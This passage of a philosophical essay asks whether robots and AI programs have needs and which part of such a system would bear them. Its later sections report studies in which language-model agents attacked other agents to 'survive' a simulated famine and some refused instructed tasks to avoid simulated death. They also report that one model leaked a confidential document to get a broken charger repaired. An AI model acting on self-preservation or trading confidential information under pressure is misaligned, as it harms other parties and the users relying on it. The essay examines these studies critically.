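But a circle of control doesn't show where the robot ends. It passes through the floor, and the circle for recharging passes through the dock, so we could say that the robot and the dock together have the need. Enactivists can draw a boundary for an animal because they hold that a system consists of what it produces and maintains. The inspection robot maintains almost nothing, so by this standard it has no boundary and no needs. The enactive view supports the claim that a robot's needs would belong to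 an embodied agent, but only for robots that maintain themselves.

### The part-whole mistake

Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Hacker, a philosopher, give a different reason for favoring wholes over parts. Neuroscientists often write that the brain knows, decides or believes something. Bennett and Hacker call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Someone commits it by saying of a part of an animal what makes sense only when said of the whole animal. They trace the point to Aristotle, who remarked that saying the soul is angry is like saying it weaves or builds.

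Bennett and Hacker argue that behaviour entitles us to ascribe things like beliefs. If a small girl sees a cat run under the sofa and goes over to look for it, we can say that she thinks the cat is under there. No part of her brain can go to the sofa, bend down or look puzzled when there is no cat. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that parts of the brain "sort of" believe things, as a young child sort of believes that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker reply that the child does some of what believers do, such as pointing to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is, but a part of a brain does none of it.

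Their principle seems to fit the inspection robot well. The whole machine drives to its dock and the onboard computer doesn't, so if anything there wants charge, it should be the machine. But Bennett and Hacker wouldn't say the machine wants charge either. They think ascribing psychological properties to computers is also a mistake, but a different one, because a computer on a desk isn't part of an animal. We use it to get the results of a calculation, as people once used a slide rule, and in their view nothing literally calculates in either case.

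A more serious difficulty with using their argument here is that "needs" isn't a psychological word in the way that "believes" is. We don't look for behaviour before saying that a plant bulb in a cellar needs water. Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, describe the fallacy as ascribing to parts the psychological predicates that apply only to the behaving animal as a whole. So "my brain wants coffee" is an example of it, but "my brain needs glucose" isn't. Bennett and Hacker also allow that some words apply to parts as well as wholes, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch.

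What is true of a whole may not be true of its parts, and this applies to needs too. When Bennett and Hacker wrote, the United Kingdom belonged to the European Union, but London, though part of the United Kingdom, did not. Likewise, even if the planner is part of the robot and the robot needs charging, it doesn't follow that the planner needs charging.

Bennett and Hacker also have a good argument against identifying the whole with its controlling part. When the philosopher John Searle suggested that human beings are embodied brains, they replied that he would then weigh about three pounds and be seven inches tall. By the same reasoning, if the inspection robot were its planner, it would have no wheels and would never have been inside the refinery.

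### How a part's need depends on the whole

Parts of an organism can literally have needs. Brains need glucose, hearts need oxygen, leaves need light, and muscles need rest. The view that needs belong only to the whole agent is therefore too strong.

We can still ask what the heart needs oxygen for. One answer passes through the whole animal:

1. The cat can't stay alive unless its blood circulates.
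2. Its blood circulates only if its heart pumps.
3. The heart can't pump without oxygen.
4. So the heart needs oxygen to do what keeps the cat alive.

The heart has this need, but the end it serves is the cat's. We can call such a need derived. A derived need disappears when the whole no longer has any use for the part. When a surgeon removes an inflamed appendix, she ties off its blood supply first. The appendix can't survive without blood, but the patient has no need for it to survive. With a tumour, the patient is better off if it gets no blood.

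The tumour still seems to need blood, because its cells keep themselves alive and divide, whatever this does to the patient. Some needs inside a body therefore don't derive from the body's own needs.

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose a thought experiment to identify which biological systems are candidates for having goals. It also offers a way to find out which parts of a robot might have the need. We imagine isolating a thing and placing it elsewhere in its normal environment. If it can maintain itself and reproduce there for a while, it is a candidate. If it survives only when someone fits it into a particular place in a larger system, any goal more plausibly belongs to the larger system.

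Most organs fail, because they have to be in the right place with the right vessels connected. Even a skin graft usually dies unless it gets a blood supply. A human gene fails too, because a cell won't normally copy a gene in isolation. Most organisms pass, and so do many cells, though not the long motor neurons of large animals. Whole honeybee colonies also pass, and beekeepers move them routinely. Bourrat and Barron call it a form of "metonymic fallacy" to ascribe a goal to a part when only the larger whole has it.

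So a heart may involve two kinds of need. The organ needs oxygen to pump blood for the cat, and many of its cells need oxygen to stay alive. A robot's motor has nothing like the second kind. It needs current to turn a wheel, and the wheel has to turn for the robot to reach the valves that the refinery's operators want checked. If the whole robot has no end of its own, the motor can't give it one, and the motor needs current only for the operators' ends. A robot with living parts is an exception. The bacteria in EcoBot-II needed food whether or not the robot needed anything.

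Bourrat and Barron restrict their test to biology, but it also gives a sensible ranking of the inspection robot and its parts. With 100 Wh left, the whole robot can drive back to its dock from anywhere nearby and recharge, while a loose battery or motor would stay where it was put. The robot still fails the test as they state it, because it can't repair or reproduce itself, but it comes much closer to passing than its parts do.

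The result depends on which environment we choose, as Bourrat and Barron acknowledge. Some stretches of DNA, called retrotransposons, can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. One type carries instructions for the proteins that do the copying. Another lacks these instructions and can spread only where the first has supplied the proteins, so it is a candidate in some cells and not in others. Similarly, the robot's planner will run on almost any computer in the data center, but it can't do anything on a memory stick left in a refinery corridor.

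Some biologists would ascribe goals far more freely. Michael Levin, for example, treats cells, tissues and organisms as agents at several levels. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) extend the approach to engineered and hybrid systems. They look for what all active agents have in common, whatever they are made of and however they came about, and they judge descriptions by whether people can test them and use them to make discoveries. On this approach, experiments should settle whether the robot's motor controller has a goal. If engineers find new and useful behaviour by treating it as an agent, that counts in favour of calling it one.

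This might be good advice for engineers, but it doesn't help much with needs, because it can be useful to describe a part as having a goal when it has none of its own. Bourrat and Barron consider the heart a poor candidate for having goals, even though "the heart is for pumping blood" is a convenient explanation. It may be just as convenient to say that a motor controller "tries" to hold a steady speed, even if nothing is bad for the controller when the speed drops.

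### Doing, wanting and needing

Perhaps computers can't have needs because they never do anything. In *Rage against the machine*, the philosopher Noë claims that computers don't write, play games or even compute. On this view, people do these things with computers, and any intelligence we associate with a calculator or a pencil belongs to its inventors and users.

Noë's reason is that human activity always includes some resistance to the activity itself. A pianist has to adapt her hands and posture to a machine of about 12,000 parts, and she makes music partly by struggling against it. Speakers change their language by arguing over what words mean. Computers, by contrast, make moves in games that exist because of human concerns. They have no concerns of their own and invent no new games.

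If Noë is right, it is misleading to say that the planner sends the robot anywhere, because the refinery's staff send it, using a computer. The need for charge then most naturally belongs to the refinery. But his argument gives no reason to think that the whole robot has the need rather than its computer, because he denies that any machine resists in the relevant way, and adding wheels to a computer wouldn't give it concerns.

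Noë's claim also doesn't rule out needs by itself. A patient in a coma needs fluids and an oak needs water, though neither is struggling with the rules of anything. Noë quotes Jonas's remark that irritability, the capacity of living things to respond to disturbance, is the germ of having a world, so he may count the oak's responses to drought as a very simple form of concern. But then the oak differs from the computer in whatever makes a disturbance matter to it, rather than in criticism or invention, and we are back to asking what the oak stands to lose.

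According to the biologist Daniel McShea in *Teleology*, anything directed at a goal moves within a larger "field" that steers it. A homing torpedo, for example, moves within the sound that spreads from its target. The sound guides the torpedo back on course wherever it starts and wherever a current pushes it. McShea suggests that wants work in the same way. A man who sets out to post a letter stops to bring in the newspaper, answers a phone call and takes a detour round a closed road, but he still arrives at the post office. On this theory, his want is a large-scale brain state that surrounds and steers the smaller processes that produce his thoughts and movements.

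Logic alone can't supply such a state. McShea imagines a purely logical being that sees a bear charging and correctly concludes that the bear will eat it, but does nothing because it doesn't care. Similarly, a planner can calculate that the battery will be empty in 20 minutes, but the robot will do nothing about it unless something also steers it toward the dock.

But steering can come from outside. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) compare a swimmer carried away from the shore by a current with one who swims away to escape some noisy children. Only the second is acting as an agent, because her own wants direct her muscles. Babcock and McShea conclude that something is an agent to the extent that the fields guiding it are inside it. They think a bacterium swimming toward food has a little agency, and a rock falling down a well has hardly any.

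By this standard, the inspection robot's agency depends on whether we count the planner as part of it. If we do, the guidance is internal. If we count only the machine in the corridor, its instructions come from hundreds of kilometres away, and it resembles the swimmer in the current. In *Machine wanting*, McShea (2013) allows that one thing might contain another virtually, in a computer, but he suspects that goal direction works better when the containment is physical. Walter's tortoises are an easier case because everything was on board, and their steering weakened directly as their batteries ran down.

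But McShea's theory is about wanting and direction, and we can use one of Babcock and McShea's own examples to separate these from need. Dung beetles roll their balls away from the pile to keep other beetles from stealing them, steering straight by the pattern of polarized light in the sky. When experimenters put small shields on some beetles' heads to block their view, the beetles could no longer find their way, but they needed food as much as before. There can also be direction without need, since gravity directs the falling rock to the bottom of the well even though the rock needs nothing.

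### The gauge, replacement and disconnection tests

If direction and need can be separate in a beetle, they can be separate in a robot. We can look for what has the robot's need by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the need changes.

One evening the robot's battery gauge sticks at "full", and the planner, which has no other information about the battery, sends the robot on one round after another. After five hours of driving, the robot stops in a corridor, while the display in the control room still shows 400 Wh. The robot can't move until someone charges it, so it needs charge even though the number in the program is high. The need therefore can't belong to that number or consist in its being low.

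The opposite fault leads to the same conclusion. If the gauge sticks at zero when the battery is full, the planner keeps the robot at its dock all night, although the robot needs no charge. The planner's behaviour depends on the gauge reading, but whether the robot needs charge depends on the battery itself. Similarly, people whose sense of thirst weakens in old age may need water without wanting it.

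The gauge test rules out only the variable. The process on the onboard computer stopped when the wheels did, so that process or the computer might still have the need.

Suppose the battery holds 30 Wh, and a technician replaces the onboard computer with another of the same model running the same program. The robot still can't complete its 160 Wh round without charging. If the need had belonged to the old computer, removing that computer should have removed the need. On the technician's bench, the old computer requires electricity to run, but not to get round the refinery.

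If the new computer has taken over the need, it has done so because of its place in the robot, which we can describe only by describing the robot. The technician can also replace the wheels, the motors and even the battery without changing what the robot requires for its round, as long as the new battery also holds 30 Wh. A full battery would remove the need by meeting it, so we would learn nothing about what had the need.

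This shows that the robot's need is not just the need of one particular part, though the parts may have needs too. Someone with a heart transplant needed oxygen before the operation and needs it afterwards, and both hearts needed oxygen while they were beating.

If the refinery instead replaces the entire robot with a second, fully charged one, the second robot checks the valves, and the refinery no longer needs the first one charged. The first robot still can't move. If it still has a need, the need is its own, but we would have to explain why sitting in the corridor is bad for it when nobody is waiting for its photographs.

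Finally, we can cut connections. Suppose the robot is standing in the corridor with 100 Wh left and no rule for what to do without instructions. What fails depends on what we cut:

| | Machine in the corridor | Planner in the data center | Night's round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery goes flat | Stops | Keeps running | Fails |
| The radio link breaks | Stands still, for up to five hours | Keeps running | Fails |
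| The data center loses power | Stands still, for up to five hours | Ends | Fails |

The machine in the corridor needs charge to keep working, and the planner needs the data center's electricity. Neither stops just because the other has run out of power, but the round requires both to be working, as well as the link between them.

An animal's brain and legs share a blood supply. Even if a spinal injury cuts off the signals between them, both suffer when the animal has nothing to eat. So there are two reasons to treat them as parts of one thing with needs: the brain normally controls the legs, and both depend on the same supply. The robot's planner controls the wheels but shares no supply with them, so nothing joins them when the radio link breaks.

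This suggests that the robot's needs may not all belong to the same thing. The need for charge most likely belongs to the machine in the corridor, because the machine is what stops when the charge runs out. The larger system needs the link, since the machine and the planner can each keep running without it but can't inspect valves together. The larger system also needs its machine to have charge, in the way that someone who walks to work needs her legs to have blood.

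In a robot vacuum cleaner that does its own planning, the planner, the computer and the wheels all run on one battery and stop together when it is empty. It makes little difference here whether we say the machine or the embodied agent needs charge, because they are the same thing. The embodied-agent view was modelled on animals, and it best fits robots whose parts, like an animal's, depend on one energy supply and stop together without it.

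### One program with ten bodies, and one body with many programs

Suppose the refinery buys nine more robots, and a single running planner process in the data center directs all ten. Robot 3's battery is flat and robot 7's is full. If the planner is what has the need, does it need charge or not?

The planner controls robot 3 much as a person controls a hand, so someone could argue that the planner needs charge in robot 3 just as a person with a cut hand needs a bandage on it. But if the hand bleeds badly enough, the whole person is in danger, including the other hand. When robot 3 goes flat, the other nine robots lose nothing, and the planner keeps running even if all ten go flat.

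The planner may not need robot 3 for its task either. A round uses 160 Wh, so robot 7 can do both its own round and robot 3's on 320 of its 400 Wh, if the night is long enough. Checking the valves then doesn't require robot 3 to have any charge. But robot 3 still can't move without charge, so here too the machine requires something that the planner's task doesn't.

Suppose instead that the ten robots had a common power supply. They worked a generator that charged batteries, carried the charged batteries to one another, and had no other source of power. If several robots failed, the generator would stop, and the rest would soon run flat. The group would then be more like a honeybee colony, and it would make more sense to say that the ten together needed charge, because they depended on one another for power. The same would be true if the ten robots ran separate programs.

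If each robot instead runs its own copy of the planning program, there are ten running processes but only one program, just as two people can own the same book. "The program needs charging" then has no clear meaning, because each process has its own map and its own record of a battery, while the stored program has neither.

The reverse arrangement is one body that runs several programs in turn. A route planner directs the robot until midnight, when an engineer stops the planner and starts a different one. The battery holds 50 Wh before and after the change. If the need for charge belonged to the running process, one need would end at midnight and another would begin, even though nothing had happened to the battery. It is simpler to say that the machine needed charge all along, just as a hungry person stays hungry when she changes her plans for the evening.

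But a change of program can change what the robot needs for its task. Suppose the battery holds 100 Wh. Just before midnight, the robot needs charging to complete a 160 Wh round. At midnight, a second program has it stand where it is and watch a gate for two hours, which uses 40 Wh and leaves enough for the 40 Wh drive home. The robot no longer needs charging for anything it has to do that night, even though nobody has plugged it in and it will still stop when its battery is empty.

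## Judging programs that have no body of their own

The inspection robot's planner doesn't need the robot's charge, but it might need something of its own, such as electricity for its computer, memory to run in, or just to keep running. We can ask the same about programs with no body to control. The most familiar are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly calculating what is likely to come next.

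Suppose the refinery's engineer spends an evening discussing a leaking valve with a language model, then reads that the model's maker plans to shut it down. "It needs electricity like the rest of us," she says. To judge her claim, we have to know what "it" refers to.

### What "the model" may mean

At least four things go by that name.

- The stored weights are the numbers that training adjusted. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each is a file of 140 gigabytes.
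- A running process loads the weights into the memory of a group of chips and uses them to produce text. One process usually works on many people's messages at once.
- A conversation is the record of everything the engineer and the model have written to each other. Each time she sends a message, the data center gives the record to a process, which may not be the one that handled her last message.
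- The character is the speaker who seems to be present in the text, perhaps a patient assistant with a name and a sense of humour.

Some people define an individual more broadly. *The Pando Problem*, named after a grove of aspens with one root system, describes how a single individual could include all the conversations that use the same weights, or even a whole family of models that keeps its name while its maker updates the weights.

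Pausing, copying, deleting and restarting affect the four candidates differently:

| | Pause | Copy | Delete | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | No effect | A second identical file | Lost only if no other copy exists | Any computer with enough memory can load them again |
| Running process | Keeps its place while the power stays on | Two processes, which differ once they handle different messages | Ends | A new process starts from the same weights |
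| Conversation | No effect, even for a year | Two conversations with the same past | Can't continue | Continues from the saved record |
| Character | Doesn't appear for a while | Speaks in several conversations at once | Gone only when nothing can produce it any more | Appears again in a new conversation |

A model's weights stay intact on a disk without electricity, so they need at most a disk that doesn't decay.

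The running process needs electricity at every moment and at least 140 gigabytes of memory. Like the freezing robot, it ceases to exist when it stops. Ceasing to exist didn't seem enough to give the robot needs of its own, and even less is lost when a process ends. If it ends halfway through a sentence, another process can load the same weights, read the record and finish the sentence, though perhaps in different words.

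A conversation needs its record and some process to continue it, but it doesn't need to keep running. If the engineer goes home at ten and writes again at seven, no computer has worked on her conversation for nine hours, and this hasn't harmed it. Copying makes it harder to say what a deletion loses. If a technician copies the conversation and deletes the copy a second later, nothing is lost, because the original still contains everything in the copy. But if the engineer has spent an hour asking the copy about a different valve, deleting it loses that hour of conversation.

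The character needs only whatever would let it appear again, which might be the weights, a description of how it talks, or both.

So the engineer's remark is true of the process but false of the weights. It is true of the other two only in the sense that they can't keep speaking without electricity.

### What lasts through a conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers asks what a user is talking to. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the candidates he considers as the model, the hardware that runs it, virtual instances and threads. A thread is a series of separate bursts of computing, each receiving the conversation so far from the one before. Chalmers concludes that we talk to a virtual entity bound to such a thread, not the abstract model or any piece of hardware.

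He supports this by comparing the thread to a shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers in several places may store and update the cart, but it is still one cart that a customer can fill on Monday and pay for on Tuesday. On this view, if the engineer's interlocutor needs anything, it needs its record and access to suitable weights, but it doesn't need any particular computer to stay on.

Chalmers describes the interlocutor as a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". He uses the prefix to say that the interlocutor behaves as though it had beliefs and desires, while leaving open whether it really has them. Congdon complains that this account deals mostly with the mechanics of language models and leaves out experience. But the mechanics are a sensible place to start when judging needs, because what a thing requires depends on how it works.

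The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks there is no interlocutor at all. In passages quoted in *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, he points out that a data center in Vancouver might process one step of a conversation, one in Virginia the next, and one in Texas the step after that. Nobody moves from one to the next. He compares the record of the conversation to the notes that British doctors leave for one another. If a patient sees a different doctor at every appointment, thorough notes don't make them the same doctor.

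The article replies that a doctor's state of mind depends on much more than the notes, such as whether she has had coffee, whereas a language model receives only the text. A fairer comparison would use doctors with identical brains and histories. The article also appeals to Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, whatever causes it. On that view, the physical location of the process that maintains the continuity doesn't matter.

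This dispute affects needs because whatever has a need must last long enough to reach or miss the end that the need serves. If Birch is right, no speaker lasts from one reply to the next, so no speaker can need tomorrow's reply. If Chalmers is right, something does last, but it is still only a possible bearer of needs, because the shopping cart lasts too and nobody thinks it needs to keep its contents.

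Others locate the mind in the character. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, call Birch's position illusionism and defend the alternative that a character may have a mind that continues over time. *Where is the Mind?* presents three candidates as the strongest: a virtual instance, a persona within one instance, and a persona that belongs to the model. If Chalmers is right, the engineer ends the thing she was talking to when she closes her conversation for good, but if the mind is a persona that belongs to the model, she ends nothing, because the same persona is still available in the model.

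### Whether a data center has a metabolism

Someone might argue that language models have something like a metabolism. Data centers take in large amounts of electricity, get rid of waste heat, and keep their chips within a safe temperature range.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) answer in their paper *Position* that this confuses maintaining the hardware with the nature of the algorithm. The data center uses the energy, while the model is a logical pattern that people impose on silicon, and the silicon has no interest in whether the pattern survives. When the power fails, the hardware merely stops carrying out instructions, whereas an organism begins to decay once its metabolism stops.

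The distinction is useful for identifying what the electricity maintains. It keeps the chips powered and cool so they can carry out instructions, but it doesn't rebuild the weights, which stay the same throughout the day. Technicians replace the data center's failed disks and chips, so although the data center might seem a better candidate for having needs than the algorithm, it is in much the same position as the inspection robot.

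This reply is in some tension with Bekkers and Ciaunica's claim that there is no fact about where an AI ends and its chips, its computer cluster and the power grid begin. If there is no such boundary, it is hard to see how the energy can go to the support system and not to the AI. They could answer that the algorithm is abstract and has no location, but then, like a number, it can't need electricity.

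Their wider aim is to show that we may unplug an AI that begs to continue. They imagine a single plug and two systems that depend on it: an AI that claims to be conscious and afraid of death, and the incubator of a baby born at 36 weeks. In outline, they argue:

1. A view they call biological idealism explains consciousness better than physicalism does.
2. On this view, a subject has to maintain a boundary between itself and everything else, and only self-production can do that.
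3. Current AI systems don't produce themselves.
4. So they aren't subjects, and nobody is harmed if we unplug them.

Idealism is the view that mind or experience, not matter, is fundamental. Bekkers and Ciaunica compare reality to an ocean in which a stone is a ripple and a living thing is a whirlpool that holds itself apart from the surrounding water. In this comparison, metabolism is how the whirlpool looks from outside. They present this view as simpler than physicalism, which they say can never explain how physical processes produce experience.

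Few philosophers are idealists, so it matters how much of the argument works without the first step. The third step still works, because we can find out whether a system makes its own parts without settling what reality is made of. The distinction between the algorithm and its support system doesn't depend on idealism either. The second step is weaker without idealism, because we then need a reason other than the whirlpool comparison to think that only self-producing things can be subjects.

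Even the full argument is about experience, and an oak may need water whether or not it experiences anything. Only the argument from organizational closure is therefore relevant to needs. Language models don't produce themselves, so that argument gives us no reason to ascribe absolute needs to them. Bekkers and Ciaunica accept that the test doesn't depend on what a system is made of, and they would count a silicon system that built and maintained itself as a new form of life.

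A cleverer program wouldn't pass this test just by looking after itself. Suppose a language model earned money by answering questions and spent it renting computers to run on. It would secure its own energy, as a robot does when it drives to its charging dock, but people would still make the chips, replace them when they failed and keep the building cool.

### From desires to needs

The best case for needs in a program starts from desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing programs may have desires, and that things can therefore go well or badly for them. These programs are *language agents*, which combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences.

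Their main example is a set of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent began with a short written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program added what the agent observed to a running memory, and used the language model to pick out what was important, draw general conclusions and plan the next day. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and included their answers in the plan.

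Whether the agent wanted to hold a party depends on what a desire is. On a theory that many philosophers accept, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Another theory says that something has a desire if we can make good sense of its behaviour by supposing that it does. The agent seems to have wanted the party on both theories. On a third theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it, so the agent wouldn't have wanted the party unless it can feel pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a theory of wellbeing, on which a life goes better the more its desires are satisfied. If the agent did want the party and this theory of wellbeing is right, the party's success was good for the agent.

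They don't discuss needs at this point, but one more step takes us there:

1. The agent desires that the party take place.
2. Nobody else will organize it, so it can't take place unless the agent keeps running until Valentine's Day.
3. So the agent needs to keep running, for the party to take place.
4. It can't keep running without electricity, so it needs electricity for the same end.

If the agent really has the desire, these needs belong to it more fully than the need for charge belongs to the inspection robot, because they serve the agent's own aim, as Thomson requires of instrumental needs. A researcher typed the goal into a file, but that wouldn't make it any less the agent's, just as parents' plans don't make their daughter's ambitions any less hers.

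But the needs are still instrumental. If the researcher deletes the sentence about the party from the agent's description and memory, the agent no longer desires the party, so it no longer needs to keep running for it, even though nobody has supplied any electricity. A cat, by contrast, still needs food when a drug takes away its appetite. If the researcher instead wrote that the agent desires to be shut down before the weekend, then by the same four steps it would need someone to cut its power.

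Defenders of the argument might reply that the theory of wellbeing changes this. If a frustrated desire makes the agent's life go worse, it harms the agent, and philosophers such as Wiggins connect absolute needs with avoiding harm. This is a good reply, but the harm depends on the desire. If the sentence were deleted from the file, staying off would no longer be bad for the agent, whereas McLeod's wild plant needs water regardless of any desire.

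In a footnote, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow that growing is good for a plant in some sense, and not just useful to others, but they deny that this gives it wellbeing. So if they are right about both plants and Smallville agents, an agent has wellbeing even though it has no absolute needs, and a fern's absolute needs don't give it wellbeing. Whether the agent's wellbeing could matter morally if the agent feels nothing is a separate dispute.

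### Agents that forage in a simulated world

Researchers have also looked for needs in how language models behave under threat. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents on a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gains 50 from a square with food. Agents can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or attack a neighbour and take its energy. The researchers don't tell the agents to survive, but they do tell them that an agent whose energy drops below zero will "die".

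In the harshest trials, two agents started next to each other with no food anywhere and 20 units of energy each, enough for about ten moves or twenty turns of standing still. With the standard instructions, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%, and the other five models never attacked. One agent announced its attack with the message, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

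The researchers then added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a gap that large would appear in about 8% of such comparisons even if the added sentence had no effect.

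In another experiment, a single agent had instructions to fetch treasure within 20 steps. With a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed poison, and the instructions warned that stepping on it meant dying soon, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only a third of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. An agent might turn back in order to survive, but it might also do so for the sake of the task, since a dead agent can't collect treasure.

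Masumori and Ikegami call the results evidence of "genuine survival instincts", but they also think it remains open whether the agents have genuine goals or are doing sophisticated pattern matching. Their explanation is that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, which models learn when they learn to predict text. They found that replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording made little difference, but they don't report replacing "die", which is the more interesting word to change. For example, they could have told the agents that a marker would leave the grid when counter B went below zero. The instructions also asked each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings", so it is unsurprising that the replies describe thoughts and feelings.

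When an agent ran out of energy, the program removed its marker from the grid. The model's weights didn't change, and the data center kept running for other users. If the same model played both agents, as the results suggest, one set of weights produced both the attacker and the victim. Bekkers and Ciaunica repeat an old observation that a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet. Likewise, a simulated famine doesn't leave it short of electricity. The agent that apologized did need energy to stay on the grid, but only because the researchers had written a rule requiring it.

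### A robot that couldn't dock

In another trial, language models controlled a robot with a real battery. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use a small wheeled robot to run errands in an office. The researchers work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings. The robot, a TurtleBot 4, has a base much like a robot vacuum cleaner's, with a camera, a laser scanner and a charging dock. The language model chose from commands such as "drive", "take photo" and "dock", and the robot's own software carried them out.

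Each model tried six tasks five times. One task was to find packages by the door, another was to identify which contained butter, and the last was to make a complete delivery within 15 minutes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its trials on average, while three people steering the robot with the same tools averaged 95%. None of the models ever detected that the person waiting for the butter had moved.

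In testing, a model also sent the robot down some stairs. It began to avoid stairs only after the researchers told it that the robot's body had wheels. Even then, it sometimes drove the robot closer to a staircase to photograph the danger and went over the edge.

The run that attracted the most attention happened earlier, while the researchers were still setting up. The battery was running low, the dock had stopped working, and a program kept sending Claude Sonnet 3.5 the same instruction to redock. The model's first replies were sensible, with reports that docking had timed out and the charge was at 19%, and a suggestion to check whether the robot could see the dock. After about twenty failed attempts, it produced pages of mock error messages, including "SYSTEM HAS ACHIEVED CONSCIOUSNESS AND CHOSEN CHAOS". It wrote notes from a robot's therapy session, with a diagnosis of "docking anxiety",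 and then a musical about docking, to the tune of "Memory" from *Cats*.

It is unclear whether the text expressed a need of the robot, a need of the model, or only patterns that the model had learned from human writing. People can easily see a creature in distress here. *LLM robots can't pass butter*, Andon Labs' post about the trial, reports that even when nothing was going wrong, the staff found themselves watching the robot as one watches a dog and wonders what it is thinking.

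The robot did require a working dock, or a person to plug it in, to keep moving for long. But the calm first replies described this requirement better than the musical did.

All four candidates for the model would have survived a flat battery. The weights would have been unaffected, the process would have kept running in its data center, the record of the conversation would have been safe, and the character could have gone on singing. Only the task would have failed. If a language model with instructions can have desires, perhaps this one desired to dock and needed a working dock to do so. But then the user could have ended that need by cancelling the task, and the robot would still have been just as short of charge.

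The text seems to come from learned patterns, since it borrows a line from the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and anxious robots are a stock joke in fiction. The philosopher Murray Shanahan has compared a language model to an actor in an improvised performance. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* explains his view that the model holds a range of possible characters open and settles on one at each turn. This would help explain how the replies escalated. Each reply became part of the record that the model had to continue, and once the record contained a robot having a comic breakdown, the most likely continuation was more of the same.

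However, learned words can still express a need. A child learns "I'm thirsty" from her parents, and she may be thirsty when she says it. A better test is whether the words vary with the need. In this case they didn't vary much with the battery. The charge in the text was still 19% when the model reached the musical, while the number of failed attempts had grown. A robot with a low battery and a broken dock is equally stuck whichever model controls it, yet newer models reacted differently to the same kind of trouble. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure, but the researchers couldn't get it to repeat the earlier performance.

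Sharrock and colleagues later turned the incident into a deliberate test. They led models to believe that the battery was low and the charger broken, and offered to fix the charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share what was on the screen, but told the person asking where the laptop was. The researchers don't report making the same requests with a full battery, so the test doesn't show whether the low battery affected the models' answers.

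## Separating a need from a feeling and from a moral claim

The robot that couldn't dock needed a working charger to keep moving, whether or not it minded going without one. Even people don't feel all of their needs, but we notice the painful ones most, so "it needs charging" can sound like a report of discomfort.

Refineries sometimes fill empty tanks with nitrogen to keep out oxygen, which could feed an explosion. A worker who climbs into such a tank needs oxygen immediately, but he may feel nothing wrong before he faints. The urge to breathe comes mostly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood, and he still exhales that normally. People can also feel a need they don't have. Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder, can leave someone hungry right after a large meal.

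Plants make it hard to believe that only a creature that feels some of its needs can have any. The worker can at least feel other things, but a tomato plant, on the usual view, feels nothing. It still plainly needs water. When the soil dries out, it closes the pores in its leaves, which slows its water loss, and if the drought continues, it wilts and dies. So we can't conclude that a robot has no needs just because it has no feelings.

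### Boden's argument that computers don't care

Boden (2018) argued in *The Future of Intelligence*, a public lecture at Cambridge, that the fundamental difference between people and AI systems is that computers can't care. *Robot says* (2018), her adaptation of the lecture for the magazine *Aeon*, opens with a Henry James story about a man who believes that something marks him out from everyone else. He learns near the end that nobody has ever really mattered to him. Boden remarks that this distinguishes him from other people but not from AI systems, "for which nothing matters".

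In steps, her argument is roughly this:

1. People share certain needs, from food and safety to friendship and respect.
2. We care about things because of these needs, and we accept goals only in relation to them.
3. Computers have no needs.
4. So computers have no real goals, and nothing matters to them.

Boden took her list of needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who in 1943 arranged human needs in five levels, with food and sleep at the bottom and personal fulfilment at the top. *Three rules for any article on AI*, a 2018 blog post by Taylor, reproduces long passages of the essay, including an example that explains the second step. A man queues at a bakery for a loaf of rye bread. He may be hungry, or he may want to impress a guest with his sandwiches or test the loaf for a poisonous fungus. We can't tell why the bread matters to him without knowing what further purposes it serves,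 and Boden traces such purposes back to needs.

Margaret Boden contrasts the program AlphaGo, which felt no satisfaction when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, with Garry Kasparov, who was devastated when IBM's Deep Blue beat him at chess in 1997. The New York Times obituary *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her as writing that a computer's goals are "empty of feeling". She told people who asked whether robots would take over that robots certainly wouldn't want to.

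Boden argues that caring depends on having needs, so she is not claiming that computers have no needs because they feel nothing. A tomato plant needs rain but takes no satisfaction in it. Likewise, AlphaGo's lack of satisfaction shows that it doesn't care about winning, but not that it has no needs.

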